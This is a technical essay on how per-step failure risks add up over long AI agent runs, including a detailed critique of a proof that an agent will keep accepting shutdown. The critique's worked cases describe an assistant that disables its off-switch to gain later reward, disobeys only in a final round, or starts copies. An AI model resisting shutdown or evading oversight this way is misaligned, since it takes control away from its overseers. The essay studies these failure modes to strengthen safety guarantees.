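# How failure probabilities add up over long runs: union bounds and discounting in safety guarantees for AI agents

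## From the risk of one step to the risk of a whole run

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Examples include the controller of a robot arm and a language model that edits files and runs commands until it finishes a programming task. A safety guarantee for an agent is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, the probability of the agent doing a specified harmful thing is at most a certain value. Most of these proofs begin with a single decision, because that is what people can analyse. But the people who deploy the agent care about the whole job, which may take a hundred decisions or a million. Extending the guarantee to the whole job requires adding up the failure probabilities of the individual decisions, and the method of adding them largely determines how long a job the guarantee can cover.

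### Steps, runs and failures

A step is one decision by the agent, and a run is a whole sequence of steps. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in the run that a guarantee covers.

What counts as a step is partly a matter of choice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that renamed its own account, sent a question to the wrong colleague and then waited for an answer until the run ended. The log contains 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two of them, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent. The step count must use the same unit as the risk estimate, so it is 98 if the estimate is per action and two if it is per outside change. Using the wrong count makes the total wrong by a factor of about fifty.

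A failure event is anything at a given step that the guarantee has to rule out. Fₜ denotes a failure at step t, and the run fails if at least one Fₜ happens. Wang and colleagues distinguish between faults (candidate causes), errors (deviations in the system's state) and failures (breaches of what the system had to deliver). An agent that issues a malformed command, then notices and repairs it, has made an error but has not failed. Adding up risks over steps therefore suits irreversible harms, such as the disclosure of a secret, but overstates the danger wherever the agent can recover.

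The per-step failure probability, ε, is the chance of a failure at a given step. In guarantees for agents that learn, ε is usually derived from two other quantities, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, calls model error and control error. Model error is the gap between the truth and what the agent has learned. Nayebi's agent learns the objective, so its model error is the largest difference between the learned score and the true score of any history. In other work, the agent learns how its environment behaves, and model error is the gap between predicted and actual outcomes. Control error is the gap between the best available behaviour and what the agent's planner or policy (its rule for picking actions) does. Nayebi measures it as the extra expected score that the best alternative policy would achieve.

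Both errors are measured in points of score, so they must be converted to a probability before they can be used in a guarantee. Suppose that every failure scores at least 10 points less than a safe action, and that the agent's expected score is within 0.01 points of the best possible. Then the agent fails with probability at most 0.01/10 = 0.001. If it failed more often, replacing the failures with safe actions would raise its expected score by more than 0.01 points, which contradicts the assumption. Model error also raises this bound, because it makes the agent pursue a slightly wrong score. So ε falls when the learning or the planning improves, and also when the designer increases the penalty for failure.

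The resulting number is reliable only if its assumptions hold. In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) study software that checks a language model's proposed actions before they take effect. They say each per-step figure should be an externally justified bound and "not a frequency copied from one finite experiment". They add that a failure mode the designers left out of their model has no known probability until somebody supplies one.

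### The union bound

The standard tool for the addition is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

Pr(at least one Fₜ) ≤ Pr(F₁) + Pr(F₂) + … , with one term for each of the T steps.

To prove the union bound, let N be the number of steps at which a failure happens. The quantity that equals 1 when N is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, never exceeds N. Its expected value, which is the probability of at least one failure, is therefore at most the expected number of failures, which is the sum of the Pr(Fₜ).

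Expected values add even when the events depend on one another, so the proof doesn't require independence. This makes the bound well suited to agents, whose steps do depend on each other. For example, an early mistake stays in memory and affects later steps. If each of the T steps has failure probability ε, the bound is Tε.

The proof also shows that the sum equals the expected number of failures in the run. This exceeds the probability of at least one failure by the expected number of failures after the first, so how tight the union bound is depends on how often failures repeat within a run.

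The natural comparison is with steps that are independent. A run of T independent steps gets through without failure with probability (1−ε)^T, so it fails with probability 1−(1−ε)^T. For ε = 0.001 the two calculations give:

| Steps (T) | Exact value, independent steps | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 5 |

At a hundred steps the difference hardly matters. At a thousand steps the bound reaches 1 and becomes vacuous, since no probability can exceed 1. At five thousand steps it is 5, which makes sense as an expected number of failures but is useless as a bound on a probability.

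With independent steps, the agent is still likely to fail where the bound is vacuous, and at T = 5,000 the exact failure probability is 0.993. Since no probability exceeds 1, we can cap the bound at 1, and the capped bound is then never more than about 1.58 times the exact value. The ratio peaks at Tε = 1, where the bound is 1 and the exact value is 0.632. The union bound therefore loses little accuracy when steps are independent, and if it is far too pessimistic in some application, dependence between steps must be the reason.

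### What dependence can do

At one extreme, the risk of a whole run equals the union bound, which is the sum of the risks at each step. Suppose an agent has a hidden defect that fires exactly once, at a step chosen uniformly at random from 1,000. Its probability of failure is 0.001 at each step and 1 over the whole run. The probabilities add exactly because failures at different steps are mutually exclusive.

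Failures can also be perfectly correlated. For example, an agent might misread its instructions at the start of one run in 1,000, fail at every step of that run, and never fail in the others. Each step again has a failure probability of 0.001, but so does the whole run, whatever its length. At T = 1,000, the union bound is 1, which is a thousand times too high. In general, the probability that a run contains a failure is never below the largest single-step probability and never above the sum of the single-step probabilities.

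These two agents differ in their hazard, the chance of failing at the next step given that nothing has failed so far, which their per-step failure probabilities don't show. For the agent with the hidden defect, the hazard rises from 0.001 at the first step to 1 at the last, since the defect must fire if 999 steps have passed without a failure. For the agent that misreads its instructions, the hazard is 0.001 at the first step and zero after that. Wang and colleagues write the probability of surviving a run as the product of (1 − hazard) over all its steps, which holds however the steps depend on one another. They treat the formula for independent steps only as a baseline. With 99% success at each step, that formula puts the chance of a flawless run below one half at 69 steps, but an agent may recover from an error, and dependence between steps can make the true figure much higher or lower.

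By the product formula, if the hazard is provably at most ε after every failure-free history, then the run fails with probability at most 1−(1−ε)^T. This is the same expression as for independent steps, but here it is an upper bound and doesn't require independence. It never quite reaches 1. Zhong and Zhu make an assumption of this conditional kind but add the terms, so their bound does become vacuous, as they point out. This loses little, because a bound of 0.993 is hardly more useful than a bound of 1. A much better guarantee for a long run requires evidence that the hazard falls as the run goes on.

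### How far a budget reaches

Engineers often start with a failure budget δ, the largest probability of any failure that they will accept for the whole run, and calculate how many steps it allows. By the union bound, a budget of δ covers about δ/ε steps. With ε = 0.001 and a budget of 5%, that is 50 steps, while the exact formula for independent steps allows 51. The same rule gives the per-step failure probability needed for a run of a given length. A budget of 1% over a million steps requires a per-step failure probability of one in a hundred million, and a run ten times as long with the same budget requires a probability ten times smaller.

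How much this matters depends on how hard it is to make ε smaller. When ε is the chance that a statistical estimate misleads, reducing it can take little extra data. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, certify several claims about a group of trained agents at once, from repeated simulated episodes. They divide the permitted error δ among the m claims, so that each may be wrong with probability δ/m, and the union bound covers the whole set. The number of episodes required grows only with the logarithm of m. At δ = 0.05, going from one claim to a thousand takes just under three times as many episodes. No comparable law holds in general for the mistakes an agent makes while acting, so the linear rule can be much harder to satisfy for those.

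If ε stays constant, the sum grows without limit over an endless run and eventually exceeds any budget. Zhong and Zhu state this restriction explicitly for their own bound. The sum stays finite only if the per-step risks shrink fast enough. For example, risks that start at 0.001 and fall by 1% at every step add up to 0.1 over an infinite run.

### Discounting

Discounting produces the same arithmetic even when the risks do not fall. Whatever happens at step t counts with weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below one and the first step is t = 0. Discounting comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reasons for it. The discount factor sets how much the agent values the future, with a smaller γ making it more short-sighted. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards over an endless run finite, as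 long as single rewards are bounded, which helps planning algorithms converge.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, but later steps still carry 37% of the total weight, so it is not a cut-off. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon" and uses "effective horizon" for the number of steps that carry half the total weight, which is 69 at γ = 0.99. For sums of probabilities, the relevant quantity is the total weight, 1/(1−γ).

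We can read γ more concretely by supposing that some outside cause ends the run after each step with probability 1−γ. The run is then still going at step t with probability γ^t, and its expected length is 1/(1−γ). Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that the expected undiscounted reward up to the random stop equals the discounted reward of a run that never stops. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) classes discounted problems as finite-horizon problems.

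If γ reflects a real chance of stopping, its value is a matter of fact. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an engineering process with one step per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. That is 175,200 steps, which gives a γ of about 0.999998 and an effective horizon of about 56 years. With γ = 0.99, the same process would have an expected life of about four days. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that this interpretation of γ may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the state or on the agent's actions. Their warning applies to an agent that can influence whether someone switches it off.

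### Weighting the failures, or undoing a discount

Discounting enters safety guarantees in two ways that are easy to confuse, because both put powers of γ next to failure probabilities.

A designer can discount the failures themselves. With γ = 0.99, a failure probability ε of 0.001 at every step then adds up to ε/(1−γ) = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, even over an endless run. Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018) limit a sum of this kind in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*. If the run actually has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, 0.1 is a valid bound on the chance of a failure before it stops. Otherwise, 0.1 is a weighted total, and the undiscounted chance of failure may be far higher.

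The other case is inferring ordinary, undiscounted failure probabilities from a discounted score. A failure at step t lowers the score by only γ^t times its full penalty, so a good score is weak evidence about late steps, and the bound on the failure probability must be divided by γ^t. For the earlier agent, with a failure penalty of 10 points and a shortfall of at most 0.01, the bound is still 0.001 at the first step. With γ = 0.99, it rises to 0.0027 by step 100 and about 23 by step 1,000. The bound rises even if the agent is no more dangerous at later steps, because the score is weaker evidence about them. A union bound over such terms therefore grows exponentially with T.

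Adalat and colleagues prove a simple version of the relation for a reward that the agent receives once, at the end of the episode, if it has met its goal. For episodes of at most H steps, the discounted score is at most the true probability of success and at least γ^H times that probability. Keeping the difference below 1% over 1,000 steps requires a γ of about 0.99999, which gives an effective horizon roughly a hundred times as long as the episode. Nayebi's bound for an agent that accepts shutdown over many rounds divides by γ^t at every round.

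## A proof that an agent will keep accepting shutdown

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out five criteria: the agent shuts down when people ask it to, does not stop them from asking, does not try to bring about its own shutdown, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task. Nayebi designs a score for agents and argues that an agent with the highest score meets these criteria. Real agents learn and plan imperfectly, so he also bounds the probability that an agent scoring slightly below the maximum breaks one of them. For a single decision, this bound grows in proportion to the agent's errors. Over T decisions, it also grows exponentially with T, and for most discount factors the proof needs a repair before it applies.

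### The off-switch game

The proof concerns a game between an assistant and a human who can switch it off. Each of them sees only part of the situation. In each round, which counts as one step, the assistant may first send a message. It then either carries out an action immediately, bypassing the off-switch, or proposes the action and waits for approval, or shuts itself down. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the assistant off for good.

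The assistant fails in a round if it acts without approval, shuts itself down, says something false or causes an irreversible side effect. This definition is demanding because an assistant that runs a hundred commands has to ask for approval a hundred times, and running a command without asking is a failure even if the human would have agreed to it.

Nayebi first shows that an agent maximising expected reward resists shutdown whenever it expects more reward from continuing than from stopping. He then argues that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria in every environment that contains a shutdown action, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophes that the reward fails to penalise. He instead splits the reward into five parts, called utilities, and gives the safety parts priority over the task.

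### Five utilities and their weights

The assistant's score for a round is α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the U's are the utilities and the α's are weights that the designer chooses, in decreasing order. The last column of the table below gives example weights.

| Utility | Value in one round | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down | 2.2 |
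| U₂, access to the switch | 0 if the move leaves the switch as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 | 1.2 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every sentence in the message is true, otherwise −1 | 1.1 |
| U₄, low impact | 0 if the move leaves a set of side objectives as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 | 1 |
| U₅, the task | anything from −B to B | Bα₅ = 0.01 |

The task can therefore add or subtract at most 0.01 points, while a single lie subtracts 2.2. Nayebi calls such a score lexicographic, meaning that a higher priority always takes precedence over a lower one, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. Strictly, it is still one weighted sum. In the workshop version of February 2026, Nayebi explains that the gaps between the weights make the safety utilities dominate. This works only because the task utility is bounded, since an unbounded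 task utility could outweigh any fixed penalty.

The mildest possible penalty in the low-impact utility is c_min, a value between −1 and 0. If an action could have a tiny but non-zero impact, c_min would be close to 0 and the task might be worth the penalty. The example assumes that the penalty is all or nothing, so c_min = −1.

### The bound for one round

Let P be the probability that an imperfect assistant acts without approval or shuts itself down, and suppose a second assistant behaves the same way except that it waits in those cases. Each time it waits instead, deference rises from −1 to +1, which is worth 2α₁ points. The other utilities might get worse, and Nayebi allows for a loss of up to 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. He calls the gain minus this maximum loss Δ₁, so the second assistant's expected score is higher by at least PΔ₁. The control error, ε_ctrl, is by definition the most that any other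 policy could gain, so PΔ₁ ≤ ε_ctrl, and P is at most ε_ctrl/Δ₁.

The same swap works for the other failures. Replacing a lie with a true sentence gains 2α₃ and loses at most α₄ + 2Bα₅. Replacing a high-impact message with a harmless one gains at least |c_min|α₄ and loses at most 2Bα₅. This gives three margins:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅

With the example weights, the margins are 1.18, 1.18 and 0.98. Changes in access to the switch need no separate margin, because in the one-round game the assistant cannot disable the switch while waiting.

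The assistant also has to learn the score, which brings in the model error, ε_model. Nayebi moves from true scores to learned scores and back, and each conversion costs up to 2ε_model. A union bound over the three kinds of failure then gives his Theorem 2:

Pr(failure in one round) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

For the example weights C is about 2.7. If both errors are 0.01 points, the bound is 0.136.

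The factor of 4 is unnecessary. Nayebi defines the control error on the true score, so the swap directly gives P ≤ ε_ctrl/Δ₁, with no model error term. Measuring the control error on the learned score is perhaps more natural, since the planner has access only to that score. The true gain from a swap can exceed the learned gain by at most 2ε_model, so the numerator then becomes ε_ctrl + 2ε_model. The theorem's bound is valid but loose under either definition.

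The assumption on the model error is harder to meet than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes learning each utility to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error for every history. A mean-squared error of 0.0001 allows an error of a whole point on one history in 10,000. That history could be the one in which the human reaches for the switch, so a low average error doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept shutdown. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies both the margins and the errors by ten, and the bound depends only on their ratio.

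The swap for lies also has a gap. Whether a sentence is true can depend on the hidden state of the world, so the assistant can't always pick out the false sentences and replace only those. If it stayed silent whenever it was unsure, it would also give up useful sentences that are true. With the example weights, a sentence that helps the task by the full 0.02 points is worth saying if its chance of being false is below about 0.9%, because 0.009 × 2.2 is roughly 0.02. Even a perfect maximiser may therefore occasionally say false things. The proof is sound for lies if the assistant speaks only about things it can verify.

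### The bound for many rounds

In the T-round game, the assistant maximises the discounted sum of its round scores. The control error is its shortfall in this sum over the whole run, while the model error is still a limit for each round.

Nayebi applies the swap to one round at a time. Suppose the assistant acts without approval in round t with probability Pₜ. A second assistant waits in those cases and afterwards follows the same decision rule as before. The replacement is now worth γ^t Δ₁, because the discount applies to round t. It may also change everything that happens later. The human might switch the assistant off, for example, and in the worst case every later round goes from the best possible score to the worst. If B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the largest score a round can have, the later losses come to at most γ^t ε₀, where

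ε₀ = 2B_max γ/(1−γ).

The net gain is then at least γ^t Pₜ(Δ₁ − ε₀), provided that the margin Δ₁ is larger than ε₀. On the other side of the inequality, the model error adds up over the discounted run, so the total error is

ε_γ = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1−γ).

Dividing gives Pₜ ≤ ε_γ/(γ^t(Δ₁ − ε₀)). The other two kinds of failure have the same form, and a union bound over all three gives

Pr(failure in round t) ≤ ε_γ C_Δ/γ^t,

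where C_Δ is the sum of 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) over the three margins. A second union bound, this time over rounds, adds up 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … and yields the first part of Theorem 3:

Pr(any failure in T rounds) ≤ ε_γ C_Δ (γ^(−T) − 1)/(γ^(−1) − 1).

With the example weights and γ = 0.05, B_max is 5.51 and ε₀ is 0.58. This leaves 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40 of the margins, so C_Δ is about 5.8. Over five rounds the sum is 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 = 168,421, and the fifth round accounts for 95% of it. The total error ε_γ must be below about one millionth of a point for the bound to fall below 1. To meet a failure budget of 5%, it must be below a twentieth of that.

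A discount factor of 0.05 is very unusual. It corresponds to an effective horizon of 1.05 rounds, or to a 95% chance that the run stops after each round. At a more ordinary γ of 0.99, the sum is much smaller at first, about 171 at T = 100, but it reaches 2.3 million at T = 1,000. However, the theorem as it stands does not apply at γ = 0.99, because no margin can exceed ε₀, which is 99 times the largest possible difference between two round scores.

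### Which discount factors the theorem covers

One step of the written proof needs a small correction. In the July 2025 version, Nayebi gives the gain from a swap as γ^t(PₜΔ₁ − ε₀) and then treats it as γ^t Pₜ(Δ₁ − ε₀) without explaining the change. The second expression is correct. The two assistants behave differently only in runs where the failure occurs, so the later losses also arise only in those runs and carry the same factor Pₜ. The first expression would imply only that Pₜ is at most 0.58/1.18, or 49%, even for an assistant with no errors.

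The range of discount factors is a more serious problem. All three margins must exceed ε₀. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for every γ below 1/3 when c_min = −1, and that above this value designers can clip the rewards (cap their size). He gets 1/3 by increasing α₄ alone. But α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, so the other three must rise with it, which also raises ε₀. The most favourable weights are close to 2, 1, 1 and 1, with a negligible task weight. All three margins are then 1 and B_max is 5, so the condition becomes 1 > 10γ/(1−γ), which holds only for γ below 1/11. With c_min = −0.1, the limit falls to about 0.011.

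In the workshop version, Nayebi proposes handling a small c_min by rounding impact penalties up to the next multiple of a fixed step. This makes the mildest penalty larger, but it can't move the limit beyond 1/11. Applying the same clip to every round doesn't help either, because it shrinks the margins along with ε₀. Whatever the clip, a margin can be at most twice the largest round score, and ε₀ exceeds that whenever γ is above one half.

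A better comparison has the second assistant correct its move in round t and then stay safe for the rest of the run. In later rounds it gets the full score for deference, truthfulness and the rest, so it can lose only task utility, and ε₀ shrinks to 2Bα₅γ/(1−γ). The designer can make this as small as necessary by lowering the task weight. With γ = 0.99 and Bα₅ reduced to 0.001, ε₀ is 0.198, the remaining margins are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, and C_Δ is 3.25. The bound then falls below 1 only if ε_γ is under about 0.0018 at T = 100 and under about 0.00000013 at T = 1,000. Since ε_γ includes 400 times the model error, the learned score would have to be accurate to a few parts in ten billion for the longer run.

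This repair assumes that the assistant keeps receiving the full safety score in every round after a legitimate shutdown, which Nayebi's definitions don't specify. If it stops earning points for deference once it is switched off, it can score higher by disobeying. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and the assistant expects the human to switch it off if it asks. If it disables the switch instead, it loses about 6.6 points in this round: 4.4 for deference, 1.2 for access to the switch and 1 for impact. Afterwards it can go back to asking and earn 2.2 points for deference in every round, worth about 218 points in total after discounting. A perfect maximiser would therefore disable the switch. With the example weights, this happens at any γ above about 0.75 if the run is long enough. The designer can remove this incentive by awarding the full safety score in every round after a legitimate shutdown.

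### Human benefit and loss of control

Theorem 3 has two more parts, one on whether the human is better off and one on whether control erodes gradually. In its present form, neither gives a useful guarantee over a long run.

The first result draws on Carey and Everitt (2023), who define a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability in *Human Control* and show that it implies avoidance of harm to the user. Nayebi adopts their condition that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human switches the assistant off whenever the proposed action looks worse than shutdown. In a single round, the human benefits as long as the error is at most g/((B+g)C), where g is the expected task utility when nothing fails. If g is half of B, the error can be up to about 0.12 with the example weights.

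The corresponding condition for many rounds has g − B in the numerator, and Nayebi notes that it is non-vacuous when g is at least B. But g can never exceed B, the largest value the task utility can take, and at g = B the condition allows no error. The problem comes from comparing the worst case of the assistant's work with the best case of an immediate shutdown. Defining g as the task's expected advantage over immediate shutdown would avoid this. If that advantage is at least half of B in each failure-free round, the same steps show that the human benefits whenever the failure probability of the whole run is below 20%. That probability still comes from the first part of the theorem, so it grows exponentially as before.

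Nayebi represents gradual loss of control with a meter between 0 and 1 that starts at 0 and rises with risky actions. He shows that, in runs of T rounds without failures, the probability of the meter ever exceeding a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For any fixed T this is strictly bounded away from 1, as he says, but for λ = 0.9 the bound is 0.92 at five rounds and 0.996 at a hundred. Since λ is at most 1, the bound is never below about 0.61, even for a single round.

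The growth here comes from the proof. The argument treats the meter as a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one, and bounds from supermartingales need not grow with T. A meter that starts at 0, can't go below 0 and never rises in expectation must stay at 0. But the game doesn't produce such a meter, because random noise can push it below 0 and an action that the human has approved can raise it without counting as a failure. A guarantee about gradual loss of control would need an explicit limit on how much approved actions can raise the meter in total.

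### Whether the exponential growth is real

A better proof could not remove most of the factor γ^(−t) from the main bound, given how Nayebi defines control error.

Consider an assistant that asks for approval in 999 rounds and then always disables the off-switch in round 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the last round has a weight of about 0.00004. With the example weights, the scores of any two rounds differ by at most about 11 points, so this assistant falls short of the best possible total, about 331, by less than 0.0005 points. Someone who saw only the discounted score could hardly tell it apart from a perfectly obedient assistant. At γ = 0.05, an assistant that is certain to disobey in the fifth round falls short by less than 0.00007 points.

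More generally, an assistant that is safe until the last round can fail there with probability

ε_ctrl/(γ^(T−1)Δ)

if the failure costs Δ points and the result is at most 1. No proof that starts from the same definition of control error can rule this out, so every valid bound has to grow at least as fast as γ^(−(T−1)).

Nayebi's union bound does add something on top. It treats each round as though the assistant could spend its whole shortfall there, although there is only one shortfall for the entire run. We can avoid this by comparing the assistant with one that behaves identically up to the first failure, corrects that failure and then stays safe. First failures in different rounds are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up exactly to the failure probability of the run. A first failure in round t costs at least γ^t(Δ − ε₀), where Δ is the smallest margin, and no round has a lower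 weight than the last. The probability of any failure is therefore at most

ε_γ/(γ^(T−1)(Δ − ε₀)).

Only the largest term of the sum over rounds remains. At γ = 0.05 and T = 5, this replaces 168,421 with 160,000, a reduction of only 5%. At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, it replaces 2.3 million with about 23,000. The improvement is never more than a factor of 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, and the remaining term still grows exponentially with T.

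In his blog post summarizing the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi writes that under planning and learning errors the failure probability "degrades linearly rather than exponentially". This is correct for the size of the error, since halving ε_γ halves the bound, but not for the length of the run. At γ = 0.99, going from 500 rounds to 1,000 requires an error about 150 times smaller to keep the same bound. The length of the run is probably the more pressing question for anyone deploying an agent. In a talk in January 2026, Nayebi said that whether the failure probabilities are acceptable depends on the deployment. That seems right, but any such assessment has to include the horizon.

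The bound also leaves out other agents that the assistant creates. Theorem 3 assumes that they all inherit the five utilities, but its failure event covers only the original assistant's moves. An agent that inherits the utilities may still have a different control error. If the assistant starts nine copies that each act for T rounds, a guarantee for the whole group needs an error bound for each copy, and the union bound must add the failure probabilities of ten runs, including the original's.

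### Measuring the error in each round

A commenter on the blog post argued that an agent that ranks one objective strictly above the others will attend only to that objective unless it can predict with certainty how its actions affect that objective. The commenter concluded that such a design would need an agent that looks only a short way ahead. Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities each test only a single step. Waiting satisfies the deference test in each round, whatever happens later, and the low-impact test compares the present move with doing nothing. Only the task has a long horizon, and it has the lowest priority, so he concluded that discounting never creates pressure against the safety utilities.

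The reply describes the individual utilities well, but the assistant in the theorem maximises their discounted sum over the run, so it can fail one test in order to pass more tests later. The assistant that disables its switch to keep earning points for deference is an example. The reply would be right for an assistant that maximises its safety score in each round without regard to later rounds.

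For such an assistant there is a simpler bound. Suppose that in every round its expected score for that round alone is within ε_ctrl of the best available, and that the learned score for the round is within ε_model of the true one. Theorem 2 then applies to each round separately. The failure probability is at most C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) per round, and the union bound gives

Pr(any failure in T rounds) ≤ T·C·(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

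This expression has no discount factor and no condition on the later rounds. The table compares how the bounds grow. Each entry is the number that multiplies the error and the constant C or C_Δ.

| Rounds (T) | Theorem 3, γ = 0.05 | Theorem 3, γ = 0.99 | Error limited in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 168,421 | 5.1 | 5 |
| 100 | about 7 × 10¹²⁸ | 171 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 6 × 10¹²⁹⁹ | 2.3 million | 1,000 |

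At γ = 0.99, the two approaches hardly differ up to the effective horizon of 100 rounds. After that, the discounted bound grows faster. For a failure budget of 5% over 1,000 rounds, the round-by-round version allows a combined error of about 0.00002 points with the example weights. That is strict, but about 2,700 times as large as the error the repaired Theorem 3 would allow.

The improvement comes from a stronger assumption. A limit on the discounted shortfall barely constrains the assistant in round 1,000, whereas a limit for each round requires it to be as reliable then as in round 1. If training only optimises a discounted score, a low training loss isn't enough evidence of that reliability, and testers would have to sample decisions from late in long runs. Such testing is easier for the safety utilities than for most objectives, because a tester can see from the record of a single round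 whether the assistant asked for approval. The commenter accepted that the formalism achieves its aim and saw the remaining challenge as building an AI that is suitably short-sighted about the four safety utilities, which the linear bound also requires.

### Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps

Nayebi also considers an agent that an attacker has altered, so its utilities are no longer reliable. No algorithm can decide for every agent whether it will ever break the corrigibility criteria, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. For a fixed horizon of H steps, he proposes that a verifier simulate the agent many times and estimate how often it violates the criteria, adding random noise to protect private data. His proof does not establish his conclusion that finite-horizon safety is efficiently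 decidable, because the proposition counts an agent as safe only if its probability of a violation is exactly zero, while the test accepts any agent with an estimate below 1/4. An agent that fails in one run in ten would normally pass. Simulation can only make a high failure probability unlikely, and it takes more runs as the tolerated probability falls. Ruling out a failure probability of 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, even before the noise is added. Nayebi recommends repeating such audits during deployment. Each audit covers H steps and leaves some probability of failure, so these probabilities also add up over a long deployment.

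## Planning with a learned model of the world

An agent that plans by trying out actions before taking them needs a simulator, as do auditors who simulate an agent. Engineers often train this simulator, called a model, on records of what happened in the real environment. The agent may know its objective perfectly, but the model gives slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next.

A state describes the situation at one step. For every state and action, the world and the model each have a probability distribution over next states. The usual measure of the gap between them is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each next state. Suppose a move ends in a crash with probability 0.01 and the model gives the crash probability zero. The model is off by 0.01 on both the crash and the safe outcome, so the L1 distance is 0.02. The total variation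 distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is always half the L1 distance, here 0.01. ε_T denotes the largest L1 distance over all states and actions. Its subscript stands for "transition", not the horizon T.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's score in the model and its score in the world. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the first version for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment. It limits the error in each transition probability, and the limit shrinks with the fourth power of the horizon, so a run ten times as long requires probabilities ten thousand times as accurate for the same error in the score. Later researchers instead limited the L1 distance between the model's transition distributions and the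 world's, which gives a much tighter bound.

Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1 and the model predicts rewards correctly. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on, so it is at most 1/(1−γ). It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The value in the model satisfies the same equation, with the model's transition probabilities in place of the true ones.

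Let D be the largest difference between the two values over all states. After one step, two things can differ. The model puts up to ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and each misplaced unit can change the future value by at most 1/(1−γ). The rest of the run also takes place in a slightly wrong model, which costs at most D again. Both effects start one step later, so they carry a factor γ:

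D ≤ γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD.

Solving for D gives the classical bound:

D ≤ γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) appears twice, for different reasons. It is the most reward the agent can lose from one transition to the wrong state, since it may then receive no reward for the rest of the run. It is also the total discounted weight of the steps at which such a transition can happen. An error of up to ε_R in the predicted rewards adds only ε_R/(1−γ), because a wrong reward doesn't send the agent to a different state.

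### The overlap between model and world

With γ = 0.999 and ε_T = 0.02, the classical bound allows an error of 9,990 in a value that cannot exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the recursion, which counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, including probability it has already counted. The total reaches 100% after 100 steps and 1,000% after 1,000 steps.

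Their correction tracks the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap equals one minus half the L1 distance, and for a single step it is at least 1−ε_T/2. Lobel and Parr show that each further step preserves at least that fraction of the remaining overlap, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1−ε_T/2)^t.

A way to picture this is to run the world and the model side by side. While both are in the same state, we can draw their next states so that they agree with probability at least 1−ε_T/2. Once they have parted, everything afterwards may differ, but they can part for the first time only once. Adding up the discounted chance that they have parted gives

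D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

A world with two states shows that no better bound is possible from the same assumptions. In this world, the agent stays in the first state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1−γ). In the model, the agent moves with probability ε_T/2 per step to a second state, where the reward is always 0. This acts like a heavier discount, or a higher chance of stopping, and lowers the value to 1/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)). The difference between the two values is exactly the bound.

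For ε_T = 0.02 the two bounds compare as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The improvement is smaller than the last row suggests, because we can cap the classical bound at the largest possible value. If the classical bound is a share x of that value, the tight bound is a share x/(1+x), so the capped bound is never more than twice the tight one. A tight bound of 909 out of 1,000 is also nearly useless. Under either bound, ε_T has to be about 0.00002 to bring the error below 1% of the largest value at γ = 0.999. Lobel and Parr's result is valuable mainly because it settles what the assumption implies. A much better guarantee requires another assumption about the model.

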